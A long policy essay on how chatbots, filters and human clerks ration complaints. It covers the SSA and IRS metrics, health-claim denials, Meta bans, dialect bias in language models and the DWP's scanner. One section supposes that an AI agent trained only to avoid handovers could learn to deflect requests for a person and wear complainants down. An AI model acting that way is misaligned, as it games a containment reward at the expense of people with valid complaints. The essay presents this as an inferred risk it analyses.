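People may avoid a chatbot because they dislike talking to software, or because they expect to need a second conversation. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, separated these reasons in online experiments. In the main experiment, 597 participants made 33 choices about how to get a request settled. They could queue for an agent who always succeeded, or start at once with a first stage that might fail and leave them to queue for an agent as well. The first stage succeeded between 25% and 75% of the time, depending on the choice. Participants then sat through three of their choices in real time before receiving a fixed payment, so they had a reason to prefer the quicker route.

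Someone who cared only about time would have picked the two-stage route in 5.5 of every 11 choices. One version of the experiment removed both the labels and the uncertainty, so participants chose between one conversation and two. They picked two conversations 4.47 times out of 11 when each stage averaged 20 seconds, and 4.32 times when each averaged 40. They picked the two-stage route even less often when the need for a second conversation depended on chance. Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance "gatekeeper aversion".

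Labelling the routes "chatbot" and "live agent" made no clear difference when waits were short, but it put more people off the chatbot when waits were long. In a separate test where both options took equally long and always succeeded, only 56 of 113 people chose the human. People therefore seem to avoid the chatbot mainly because they might have to start again, and a dislike of software can make them more reluctant.

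Automated handling could realistically make people with valid complaints give up. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people about recent customer service and found that chatbots had resolved 34% to 42% of requests, compared with 79% to 87% for live agents. Chatbot users had usually waited less than a minute to begin.

Participants in these experiments could choose their route but could not give up, so the experiments measured only avoidance. The same reluctance might make people give up when a chatbot is the only way to complain, but the experiments did not test that. The waits also lasted only seconds or minutes, and nothing as serious as a lost income was at stake.

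A second experiment tested ways to make the chatbot more acceptable. Showing the average total time for each route raised the share of participants choosing the chatbot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were long. When waits were short, participants preferred a chatbot that said when it had no solution to one that always offered something. Kagan and colleagues also suggest giving people faster access to a live agent after a chatbot fails to help them. That would help Joan, whose problem is unlikely to be on any list of common questions.

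### What public call centres count

The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, served 68 million callers on its national phone line in the year to September 2025, 65% more than the year before. It counts callers as served whether an employee or the automated system handled the call. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, shows that the automated system went from handling about 300,000 calls a month to almost 2.9 million. The audit's figures imply that staff handled fewer calls, down from about 37.5 million to 33 million a year, although the auditors did not check the earlier year's data.

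Many of the automated calls probably succeeded, since the system can answer common questions and send out forms. But the agency has little evidence of whether they did. In its post-call survey, 87% of respondents said their problem was resolved on the first contact, but callers who dealt only with the automated system cannot take that survey. They can leave feedback on the agency's website instead. Some users told KFF Health News that the phone bot gave canned answers unrelated to their questions.

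Waiting times are also hard to interpret. The agency's average wait was 7 minutes in September 2025, but callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who accepted a callback waited about an hour. The overall average was lower than both because the agency counted anyone who accepted its first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The average also left out the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service during the year, including callbacks that the agency cancelled when staff had not made them by the end of the day.

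The auditors nevertheless found the published figures accurate, because the agency had followed its own definitions. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, defended a change in the published measures by saying that long waiting times could discourage people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The concern is fair, but people also need to know how much time to set aside.

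After an online chat about a tax debt, an employee of the IRS, the US tax service, can record the result as "resolved or deflected", a code that covers both taxpayers who got an answer and those sent to another part of the IRS. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that 54% of these chats in 2023 and 2024 were unresolved.

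The auditors' figure includes people who left before an employee joined the chat. The IRS leaves them out, which would lower the unresolved share to about 42%. The number who left early rose from about 34,000 in 2023 (records began that February) to 103,000 in 2024. All these figures are rough, because the records contained about 22,600 more result codes than chats.

People reach those chats through a chatbot that gives pre-written answers. It asks users whether its information was helpful and thanks them for their feedback, but IRS officials told TIGTA that they did not collect or review the replies. They had still credited chatbots with reducing phone calls. In 2025, the IRS surveyed users of some of its other chatbots, and 80% said the chatbot had not helped, according to the *Annual Report to Congress* by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers.

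### How containment can rise while service gets worse

The containment rate is the share of contacts that end inside an automated system without reaching a person. The IRS uses it for some of the voicebots that answer its phones. It defines a contained call as one "limited to or resolved within" the voicebot, so a caller who gives up may count the same as one who gets an answer. The rate was only 2.98% in the year to mid-September 2025. Managers could raise it by improving the voicebot's answers or by making staff harder to reach.

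Suppose 1,000 people contact an agency. Its chatbot solves 300 of their problems, and its staff solve nine in ten of the problems that reach them. The agency then adds several questions that people must answer before they can ask for a person.

| | Before the extra questions | After |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the chatbot solves | 300 | 300 |
| People who reach staff | 600 | 350 |
| Problems staff solve | 540 | 315 |
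| People who give up in the chatbot | 100 | 350 |
| Containment rate | 40% | 65% |
| Share of problems solved | 84% | 62% |

The chatbot's containment rate has risen by 25 percentage points, although the chatbot has not improved. If half of the 350 people who gave up try again and give up again, the agency records another 175 contained contacts, and the rate rises to 70%.

Another IRS measure has a similar weakness. The IRS adds up calls answered by staff, recorded messages and completed voicebot calls, then divides that total by the same total plus the number of callers it lost. Suppose staff answer 30 calls, automation completes 20 and the agency loses 50 callers, for a score of 50%. If automation completes 50 more calls, the score rises to 67%, even if staff answer no more calls and just as many callers give up. The Taxpayer Advocate Service objects that the measure does not show whether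 callers' problems were resolved.

The IRS has since changed some of its measures. It planned to introduce a "Customer Response Rate" by October 2026, which would count answered calls and chats, plus closed paper cases, as a share of taxpayers' inquiries. In the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Advocate replies that the rate must also measure whether the issue was resolved. The IRS says its newer surveys ask whether a bot helped, but people who hang up in frustration are unlikely to take them.

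Unsolved problems often lead to more calls. According to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024), Britain's tax authority, HMRC, classed 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 as "failure demand", which broadly means avoidable contact caused by something going wrong or not getting done earlier. An agency that counts only how each call ended may therefore record several successes for one person whose problem remains unsolved.

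HMRC had been trying to move people online. IFA's *HMRC castigated by MPs for cutting customers off calls* reports that in the first 11 months of 2023–24 it cut off nearly 44,000 callers who had already waited 70 minutes. A parliamentary committee said HMRC had been "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope of pushing people towards digital services, according to the same article. HMRC strongly denied this. The Chartered Institute of Taxation's *PAC report criticises HMRC's customer service deterioration* reports that the committee's chair responded by citing findings that HMRC had restricted its phone service to manage its workload and had played "deflection messages" about its online services. These callers were waiting for human staff, so a long queue can turn people away without any AI.

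### How many denied health claims go unchallenged

American health insurance shows how few people may challenge a decision. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims for care from providers in their networks, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). KFF is a health policy research organisation. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials, or roughly three in every thousand. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that patients appealed, so about a third of appeals succeeded. (The counts that KFF gives imply 63% upheld.)

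The success rate of people who appeal cannot simply be applied to everyone else, so it does not show that a third of all 85 million denials, or more than 28 million, were wrong. Patients with strong evidence, a large bill or a helpful doctor are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the remaining denials easier to defend. But illness and ignorance of the rules can stop people with equally good cases from appealing. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

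The records also include some denials where the insurer later paid for the same care under a new claim. About a quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. Insurers judge the first appeal themselves, so an upheld denial may still be wrong. Patients took only about 4% of upheld denials to an outside reviewer, and KFF could not calculate how often those reviewers agreed with the insurer.

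Even if only 1% of the unappealed denials were wrong, that would be nearly 850,000 mistakes, around nine times the number of successful appeals. KFF's figures do not show which denials software made or whether automated handling discouraged anyone from appealing.

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth, relies partly on the same kind of figure. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth relied on the tool to cut off care too early, and that the tool's error rate, based on how often appeals succeeded, is 90%. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those about breach of contract to continue.

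The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, about 20 of every 10,000 denials lead to an appeal, and 18 of those appeals succeed. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,980 denials. The 90% overturn rate is a good reason to investigate them, but it isn't the tool's error rate.

### When an AI agent gains from avoiding a handover

Suppose a supplier earns £1 for every conversation that ends without a handover from the AI agent to a member of staff. In the earlier example, the extra questions would earn the supplier another £250 per 1,000 contacts, although its software solved no more problems than before.

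Training can create the same incentive without any fee. A developer can have an agent hold many conversations, score each one, and adjust the agent to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the score depends only on avoiding a handover to a person, a reply that solves the problem scores the same as one that makes the complainant give up. The agent could learn to answer requests for a person with another suggestion, even if nobody designed it to obstruct complaints.

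No published experiment appears to have trained complaint agents with and without such a reward and compared how many valid complaints people abandon with each. The closest evidence is from Kagan and colleagues' study, which included a chatbot that always offered a solution, whether or not it had one. But the researchers scripted that behaviour, and they measured whether people chose the chatbot, not whether they abandoned a complaint. The risk is therefore inferred from the incentive the reward creates.

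An agency could pay its supplier only when a person does not return within a month. This would stop the supplier from earning money on people who call repeatedly about the same problem. However, the supplier would still be paid when people give up, because they do not return either.

### Quick answers to mistaken complaints

Defenders of automation reply that people often drop a complaint because the automated response has answered it. Someone who has misread a notice is better off learning this in two minutes than after three months in a queue, and staff then have more time for everyone else.

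Suppose 400 of 1,000 complaints are valid. A chatbot that explains decisions clearly might settle 80% of the 600 mistaken complaints and wrongly put off 10% of the valid ones, containing 520 complaints in total. A chatbot that tires people out might lose 52% of both groups, also 520. Both have a containment rate of 52%, but the first loses 40 valid complaints and the second loses 208.

Automated answers are likely to work best when the agency's records are right and the person only needs to know what they contain. Even then, 49% of users surveyed in 2025 said the IRS voicebot that tells people where their refund is had not helped, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service. For amended tax returns, the figure was 60%. Joan's problem is harder because her complaint is that the record itself is wrong.

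Reaching a person does not guarantee a good answer. Federal auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines and found that 26% of the callers had received poor service, according to Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. The faults included wrong information, improper transfers and dropped calls.

### Rules on reaching a person

Some recent laws give people a right to deal with a person instead of software. EU Directive 2023/2673, which covers financial services sold at a distance, applies from June 2026. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots, a customer can ask for a person before signing a contract and, "in justified cases", afterwards. Somebody disputing a refused insurance claim would have to rely on the second, vaguer part of this right.

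Spain passed a broader customer service law in December 2025. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecoms, and entitles customers to speak to a person instead of dealing only with an automated system. It also sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. A time limit matters because HMRC's callers were already queueing for a person when the line cut them off. The person who answers also needs to be able to change the decision, or pass the complaint quickly to somebody who can, because the powerless first tier in Dukes and Zhu's model can consist entirely of people.

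## Who gets through to a person

Even where people have a right to speak to a person, officers cannot see everyone at once. They may have time for only 300 of a month's 1,000 valid complaints, for example. Selective escalation occurs when something other than merit or urgency determines which 300 they see. The filter may rank some complaints too low, some people may write better or know someone who can help, and the operator may want certain cases examined.

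Putting some people first is often right. Someone who cannot buy food should go ahead of someone who has lost £5. A reasonable test is whether the reason for the priority would apply to anybody in the same situation. Joan Pryce's neighbour got priority because of a letter that mentioned a solicitor, which fails this test.

### Knowing somebody at the company

In 2025, an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. A third post directed a sexual insult at her. Instagram's owner, Meta, did not promptly review either threat, but the journalist knew some of its employees and complained to them. They passed her complaint to internal teams. Meta then removed the insult and gave the account a strike, which counts towards a ban, but did not act on the threats. Meta identified the threats and permanently disabled the account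 only after the employees escalated her complaint a second time.

These events appear in the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that Meta created to review its moderation. The journalist told the Board that the account's owner had also stalked her offline, and that his posts had led to a barrage of threats on several platforms. The Board agreed with the ban but said the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk". It added that a user in her position without similar connections "would be faced with no recourse". It thought the delay had been unfair to the account's owner too, since earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

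The journalist was in danger, so her complaint deserved priority, but it was prioritized because of the people she knew. The Board suggests that platforms set up dedicated channels for people at high risk of violence, including journalists and human rights defenders. Priority would then depend on danger, provided that the channels were also open to people such as a woman whose violent former partner was threatening her.

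Press attention can have the same effect as a friend at the company. More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about bans from Instagram or Facebook, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One of them, Yassmine Boussihmed, had lost her Eindhoven dress shop's account, which had over 5,000 followers. Meta reinstated her accounts after the BBC sent questions to its press office, though it soon suspended her personal one again. A 21-year-old Texan, whom Meta had accused of breaking its child exploitation rules, got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

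A new ban could also follow an enquiry. A former teacher from London spent a month appealing against the same accusation, and the BBC understands that a human moderator confirmed the ban. Instagram later apologised and restored his account. Hours after the BBC asked about him, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account.

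The Next Web reports that the *New York Times* found similar cases. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Meta said that its older tools, not its new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

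The restorations suggest that Meta could reverse a ban quickly once the right people looked at it. They do not show what share of its bans are wrong, because reporters tend to choose the most striking cases. Meta also rarely explained its reversals, so it may have made some of them to avoid bad publicity.

Users can also pay for access to support staff. Meta Verified is a subscription that includes "24/7 access to email or chat agent support", and banned users told the BBC that it was the only way to reach a person. Some people who commented on the Oversight Board's case had opened new accounts just to buy this support. They said it gave them no meaningful help, and some said Meta then disabled the new accounts as attempts to get round the ban. These claims come from the users themselves, but even if the support worked well, a fee would fail the test of fair priority, because a wrongly banned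 user who cannot afford it has just as good a complaint.

Prominent users have had protection before they needed to complain. Under a Meta programme called cross-check, a listed user's post that seemed to break the rules could stay up while people did an extra review. In a 2022 opinion, the Board said this review took more than five days on average, so a celebrity's harmful post could stay visible long after Meta would have removed the same post by somebody else. The Board concluded that cross-check seemed to serve Meta's business interests more directly than its human rights commitments. It accepted that some users need extra protection from mistaken removals, but wanted Meta to prioritise speech that matters for human rights and to review its business partners' posts separately.

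### How a complaint is written

People without money or connections may still do better if they can write a persuasive letter. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, examined 1.13 million complaints that Americans sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and 2024. The firm named in each complaint decides whether to offer money or other relief. The share of complaints that a detection program estimated were probably written with AI rose from almost nothing before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 9.8% in March 2024. After the release, firms gave relief in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that probably were not.

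Part of that gap could come from differences between the people who use AI and those who don't. Shin and colleagues therefore looked for something that made people more likely to use AI but had no other effect on whether they got relief. They chose how many homes in each complainant's area had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. They compared areas on these two measures, allowing for income, education and the content of the complaint, and estimated that using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points.

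Neither feature predicted relief in the years before ChatGPT, which supports the method. But another change in the same areas after 2022, such as in the activity of credit-repair firms, could have affected the estimate, and the earlier data would not show it. The results also suggest that people who would otherwise have done worse were more likely to use AI, so AI may have narrowed the advantage of practised writers.

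Three experiments with 1,010 participants in total tested the effect of wording more directly. In the first two, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. Participants read both edited and original complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the rating by 0.31 points among the general public and 0.32 among people who had worked in finance.

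This effect is substantial, since complaints that had won money from a real firm scored only 0.53 points higher in a pilot study than those that had not. The effect fell to 0.17 points in the third experiment, which used different complaints and kept the edited versions about as long as the originals. Participants were not spending a firm's money, so the effect on real payments could be smaller or larger.

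Clear writing can legitimately help an officer see that a complaint is valid. But the original complaints contained the same facts, so the people who wrote them deserved the same answer.

Priest tested how AI systems, rather than people, respond when a complaint's style changes. He found that complaints written in styles associated with older, better-educated and better-off people won money slightly more often. On the 1,000 complaints he had set aside for the final test, none of these gaps exceeded half a percentage point. Wording mattered more for individual complaints. For between 10% and 23% of them, depending on the system, the decision about money was not the same across all 36 styles.

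In Priest's test, rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision cut one system's gap between education levels by 94% and its gap between social classes by 87%. In another system, it reversed two gaps, so that complaints written in younger and less-educated styles did slightly better. An agency would have to test the rewriting on its own filter.

Priest's systems judged each complaint separately, but a filter may rank complaints by comparing them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) studied whether comparison makes bias worse. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version with the same intent. Three models released in 2024 rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

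When the models rated each tweet alone, they scored the standard version more favourably on almost every trait. The gaps generally widened when they rated the two versions side by side. For one model, DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size (the gap divided by how much it varied between pairs) rose by about 52%. The gaps did not widen consistently in some other versions of Llama, the family of one of the three models. Training a model to give both versions the same score reduced some of the gaps, but less reliably for comparisons than for separate ratings.

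A filter that passes a bias test on single complaints could therefore still be biased when it ranks them. However, the models in this study rated tweets rather than deciding which complaint was more urgent. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) included a decision task and tested seven dialects in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. Every model was biased against people who wrote in dialect, both in the adjectives it associated with them and in its decisions.

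A filter could also misunderstand a complaint and rank it too low. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) tested mostly small models on exam-style questions. Their accuracy fell by 5 to 20 percentage points when questions they had answered correctly in standard American English were put into African American or Singaporean English.

But a filter can interpret a message correctly and still misjudge its urgency. *Script Gap* (2025) describes a medical triage test with messages in Indian languages, which people write either in their native script or in Roman letters. One message described an emergency, stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The model interpreted the message correctly in both scripts but rated its urgency differently in each. An agency that checks only whether its filter summarises complaints correctly would miss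 this kind of error.

### Finding the most vulnerable people

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ranks its post for a good reason, to find people at risk of harm. Its letter scanner turns each letter, including any handwriting, into text and removes personal details. An AI model then looks for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide risk, domestic abuse and financial hardship. Each day analysts check the list of flagged letters and pass cases to the staff who can help. Those staff can open the original letter and decide what to do.

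If the scanner does not flag a letter, a second tool labels it by topic and staff deal with it in the usual way. In DWP's defence, the scanner adds to normal casework and does not influence benefit decisions, which is why the department lists no way to appeal against the scanner's results. This defence is reasonable if extra help for flagged people does not take staff away from everyone else. But someone in danger whose letter the scanner misses still waits longer than someone in equal danger whose letter it flags.

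Nobody outside the department can tell how often that happens, because it has published no accuracy figures for the scanner. The department says that the model made no mistakes on the test documents, which included only two real letters, and that its precision improved after adjustments to the thresholds. But precision, the share of flags that are correct, can improve even as the scanner misses more vulnerable people.

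Suppose 200 of a day's letters come from people in danger. If the scanner flags 400 letters, including 160 of these, its precision is 40% and it misses 40 people. With a stricter threshold, it might flag 150 letters, including 100 of the 200. Its precision would rise to 67%, but it would miss 100 people.

The department does publish figures for its other tool, which flags urgent online messages and misses about one in five of them. If one in a hundred of the two million monthly messages were urgent, the tool would miss about 4,000 urgent messages a month. DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling can mislead this tool. The developers may have made this worse by removing very rare words from the data, since odd misspellings are usually rare. If someone losing their home writes "evikshun", the tool might therefore miss their message and leave them waiting longer for a reply.

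The department does not tell claimants that the scanner reads their letters, according to The Independent. An internal data protection assessment said claimants "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Telling them might prompt some to describe a danger they would otherwise leave out. It might also lead advisers to recommend particular words, which would help people with an adviser more than those without one.

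### The cases an operator wants examined

Firms have a financial reason to limit how many complaints succeed. *NLP-based detection of systematic anomalies among the narratives of consumer complaints* (2023) describes relief as costly and warns that granting it often can damage a firm's reputation, because a high rate suggests poor compliance with the rules. The paper recommends measures to control the percentage of complaints that deserve relief. It also considers whether firms could filter out more of the complaints that had won relief.

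In the paper, a complaint counts as "meritorious" if the firm gave the customer some relief. A filter trained on records labeled this way would learn to reject the kinds of complaints that firms refused in the past, whether or not those refusals were right.

An operator may also influence which cases an outside reviewer sees. The journalist's case reached the Oversight Board because Meta sent it there. The Board cannot hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts under its current rules, although it has received "innumerable complaints" from them since 2020. Meta chose both the account, which had been used to threaten someone's life, and the five posts for the Board to consider. The Board agreed with Meta about the ban and all five posts.

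More than 750 public comments on the case described a different problem. Most came from users who believed Meta had banned them for the wrong reason, or who did not understand the reason. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. A case from this group would have been a harder test of Meta's system. Still, the case Meta chose exposed the company's slow response to the threats, and the Board said its decision was no "blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans accounts.

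### What escalated cases teach the people repairing the system

Which complaints the filter passes on also affects which faults an organisation repairs. Suppose benefits software wrongly stops 1,000 payments a month, 600 because councils have renumbered flats and 400 because employers reported wages late, and everyone affected complains. The filter misclassifies most complaints about flats as changes of address and passes on only 5% of them, but it passes on 60% of the complaints about wages. Officers therefore see 30 complaints about flats and 240 about wages, and they uphold them all. The agency's engineers repair the fault that appears most often in the upheld complaints, which is the one involving wages, even though the one involving flats stops more payments.

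| | Renumbered flats | Late wage reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments wrongly stopped each month | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Complaints upheld | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| Share of upheld complaints | 11% | 89% | 100% |
| Payments wrongly stopped after the repair | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Complaints upheld after the repair | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The engineers repair the smaller fault because it accounts for 89% of the complaints that officers upheld. The next month, upheld complaints fall by 89%, but wrongly stopped payments fall by only 40%. Managers could easily conclude from the drop in upheld complaints that the software now works well.

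The agency could then make matters worse by training a new filter on these records. If it treats every complaint that officers did not uphold as unfounded, the training data will include 570 valid complaints about renumbered flats as examples to reject. Only one in twenty complaints about door numbers would be labelled valid, so the new filter would probably rank Joan's letter even lower.

Cases that get through because of money or connections also give a skewed view of the system's faults. If letters from solicitors reach officers first, engineers will learn more about faults that affect people who can afford a solicitor. If a platform learned about faults mainly from press enquiries, its staff would hear a lot about shop owners with thousands of followers and little about people whose stories were too ordinary to print.

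An agency could correct for the distortion only if it knew what share of each kind of complaint got through. For example, if the 30 complaints about flats that got through were 5% of those made, there were 600 in total, and 240 complaints about wages at 60% would mean 400. The method fails if the filter passes on no complaints of a particular kind.

Prioritising some complaints causes the same difficulty, even when the priority is justified. An agency should first help people who cannot buy food, but their complaints will mostly be about faults that stop a whole payment. If engineers looked only at these urgent cases, a fault that takes £10 a month from thousands of people could remain in the software for years.

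## Whether human gatekeepers do better

An agency that switched off its filter would still receive more complaints than its officers could investigate, so a person would have to choose among them instead. That person might be a receptionist, a call handler or the clerk who opens the post. The change would protect complainants only if these people lost fewer valid complaints than the software did.

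### How overloaded officials ration their help

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the best-known account of how front-line public employees work in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with people directly and have wide discretion in applying the rules. He argued that their routines and daily choices effectively become the policy that people receive, whatever the legislature intended.

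An official who could treat one person flexibly cannot do so for several hundred. If the office becomes more helpful, more people come, but it usually doesn't get more staff. Officials therefore have a reason to keep demand down even if they care about their work, as Lipsky thought most of them did.

A queue is the simplest way to do this. It favours people who are able to wait, even though it looks fair, and it does nothing to identify those with exceptional needs. At one legal aid programme, about 40% of eligible clients given an appointment for the following week missed it. Some may have solved their problem in the meantime. Lipsky thought it equally likely that others could not attend on the day, or took the delay as a sign that the office would not help. The office's records could not show which clients belonged to which group, and a chatbot's containment rate has the same limitation.

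Officials can also make it harder to complain or apply for help. Lipsky notes in the chapter "Rationing Services" that an agency that accepts only written complaints will deter some frivolous ones, but also people who would have complained by telephone. When New York City wanted to accept fewer new welfare cases, it tightened the application process at seven centres, partly by demanding more documents, and acceptance rates fell by 17%.

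Boston's housing inspectors show how staff can quietly deflect a complaint while appearing to pursue it. Inspectors had to make several attempts to reach a tenant who had complained. Some were late for appointments or phoned when the tenant was likely to be out, and after three failed visits they could drop the case. The file would record three attempts to help. Even after a successful visit, inspectors did not have to leave the tenant a copy of their report, so a tenant could believe the complaint had worked when the inspector had decided to take no action.

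Staff may also favour easy cases. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, quotes Lipsky's observation that officials with too many clients often choose those "who seem most likely to succeed in terms of bureaucratic success criteria". In a complaints office, the criterion is often the number of cases closed. If a simple complaint takes 20 minutes and a difficult one two hours, a clerk can close 24 simple complaints or four difficult ones in an eight-hour day. Valid complaints may often be among the difficult ones, as they were in the trial of sellers' appeals, so a clerk who left difficult complaints until last could delay many valid ones.

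People misclassify complaints too. Lipsky describes a study of two legal aid offices in which lawyers began interviews by filling in a general form, then moved on to a more detailed form that the office secretary had picked as the most likely to fit the case. The questions on the forms limited what the lawyers looked for. If Joan Pryce, whose flat the council renumbered, had gone to such an office and the secretary had picked the form for people who move house, the lawyer might never have asked about the door numbers.

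Lipsky's examples come from American services of the 1960s and 1970s, and he warned readers to expect exceptions. He explains why a human office might lose valid complaints but does not estimate how many. Offices do not always discourage complaints. When Boston opened neighbourhood offices called Little City Halls, complaints about services tripled, and the sponsors were pleased because they had to prove that people used the new programme. A complaints office might also welcome complaints if its budget grew with the number of faults it uncovered.

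### What complaint staff are trying to achieve

Research on complaint handling usually asks whether people get redress and whether services improve. Gilad (2008), in *Accountability or expectations management?*, instead observed Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service from the inside. She suggested that such bodies may also serve to manage expectations of redress that professionals regard as excessive. She offered this as a hypothesis for later research, and her suggestion does not mean that staff rejected valid complaints.

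Lowering someone's expectations is useful if they have misunderstood a policy. But a handler who spends most of the day telling people why they are not entitled to money may hear Joan's story as one more misunderstanding. *An intra-organisational perspective on the role of consumer complaint handling*, a thesis covering the same ombudsman from 1981 to 2004, argues that outside pressure affects how a regulator responds to complaints only through the organisation's own ethos and controls. If so, having people handle complaints will not make an organisation responsive when its managers reward staff for defending decisions.

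For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues interviewed 17 civil servants in Amsterdam who work with AI. The researchers showed them a video about an imaginary camera car whose decisions residents could challenge, and asked what would stand in the way of such a system. According to the interviews, the city's legal staff phone people who have begun an appeal to make them feel heard, look for another solution, and offer them the chance to withdraw the appeal.

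Such a call can help the person appealing. If Joan explained the new door numbers to someone who then rang the council, she might get her money back within days, without a hearing. But a tired or intimidated person might withdraw a valid appeal, and then nobody would rule on it. A count of withdrawn appeals would include both outcomes. The city could separate them by recording whether it had changed the decision before each withdrawal. The interviews don't show how often either happens.

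One of the civil servants said that the city was quick to treat a persistent person as "a difficult citizen, annoying", and thought that ten similar complaints should make it ask whether something was wrong. Others said that complaints often reached the city but that its divided departments did not act on them properly. Several also worried that residents of affluent areas get better service because they report stray rubbish more often. Alfrink and colleagues spoke to officials in only one city, but those officials had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of their own organisation.

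Friendly staff cannot help people who never appeal. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to challenge a decision. Some of them did not know how, and others expected no reply.

### From the clerk to the designer

Before software took over, officials did not always judge each case on its merits, though supporters of a human channel sometimes write as if they did. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes officials at the Dutch student grants department before it had computers. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

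Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Each automated step required staff to standardise the step before it, so officials had less and less to decide. By the early 1980s, they were formally responsible for each application but in practice "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's answer. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected.

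Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Then cameras and a central computer took over most of the work. A driver could still appeal to a prosecutor, who would be the first official to consider the case, but the law no longer allowed a lower fine because of a missing sign. At first, the agency that collected the fines did not print its telephone number on them because it did not expect to deal with the public.

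Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion in these agencies passed to the people who designed the systems, because they had to define vague terms and turn the law into decision trees. For example, designers coded their interpretation of the rules on students' travel expenses, and a court later rejected it. A designer's mistake affects everyone, rather than just the people who see one biased clerk. An advantage of software is that, unlike a clerk, it cannot look out of the window to see who came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research that found decisions complied with the law much better when expert systems fully supported them.

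Their account applies to large agencies that decide thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and it may not extend to teaching, nursing or policing. In a follow-up, Zouridis and Bovens (2020) put organisations that use data science in the same category. At such an agency, the staff who deal with objections may be the only people who still consider individual cases. If a filter screens objections before they reach these staff, a person whose objection is rejected may go through the whole system without anyone considering their case.

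### Cases that the rule did not foresee

When the council renumbered Joan's flat, it created a kind of case that the benefits software had never processed. Alkhatib and Bernstein (2019) argue in *Street-Level Algorithms* that people have an important advantage in such cases because they can stop, ask what the rule is for, and adjust it before deciding. Software applies the rule it has already learned, and can improve that rule only after somebody corrects its decision.

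In 2008, mothers protested because Facebook had removed photographs of them breastfeeding. Facebook changed its rule on nudity to allow such pictures. Its moderators then had to decide whether the exception applied if the baby wasn't actually feeding, or if the child was much older. They debated the purpose of the rule and settled each question as it arose. A program trained on earlier photographs would have sorted the new ones without detecting that the rule was unclear about them.

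The usual safeguard is to send a case to a person when the software's confidence is low. But Alkhatib and Bernstein point out that software is often confidently wrong about unusual cases, because it does not detect that they are unusual. More training data may not help much, because if a combination of circumstances is rare enough, a hundred times as much data might contain only one more example of it.

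Lipsky's evidence weakens this argument, because an official who can reconsider a rule may not do so. He found that overworked staff depend on their routines and tend not to hear information that contradicts them. They defend their habits with remembered cases, such as the client who once lied about something similar. A clerk with 80 letters to read before five o'clock may mistake Joan for another claimant who forgot to report a move. Alkhatib and Bernstein also acknowledge that officials have used their discretion to discriminate, sometimes for decades.

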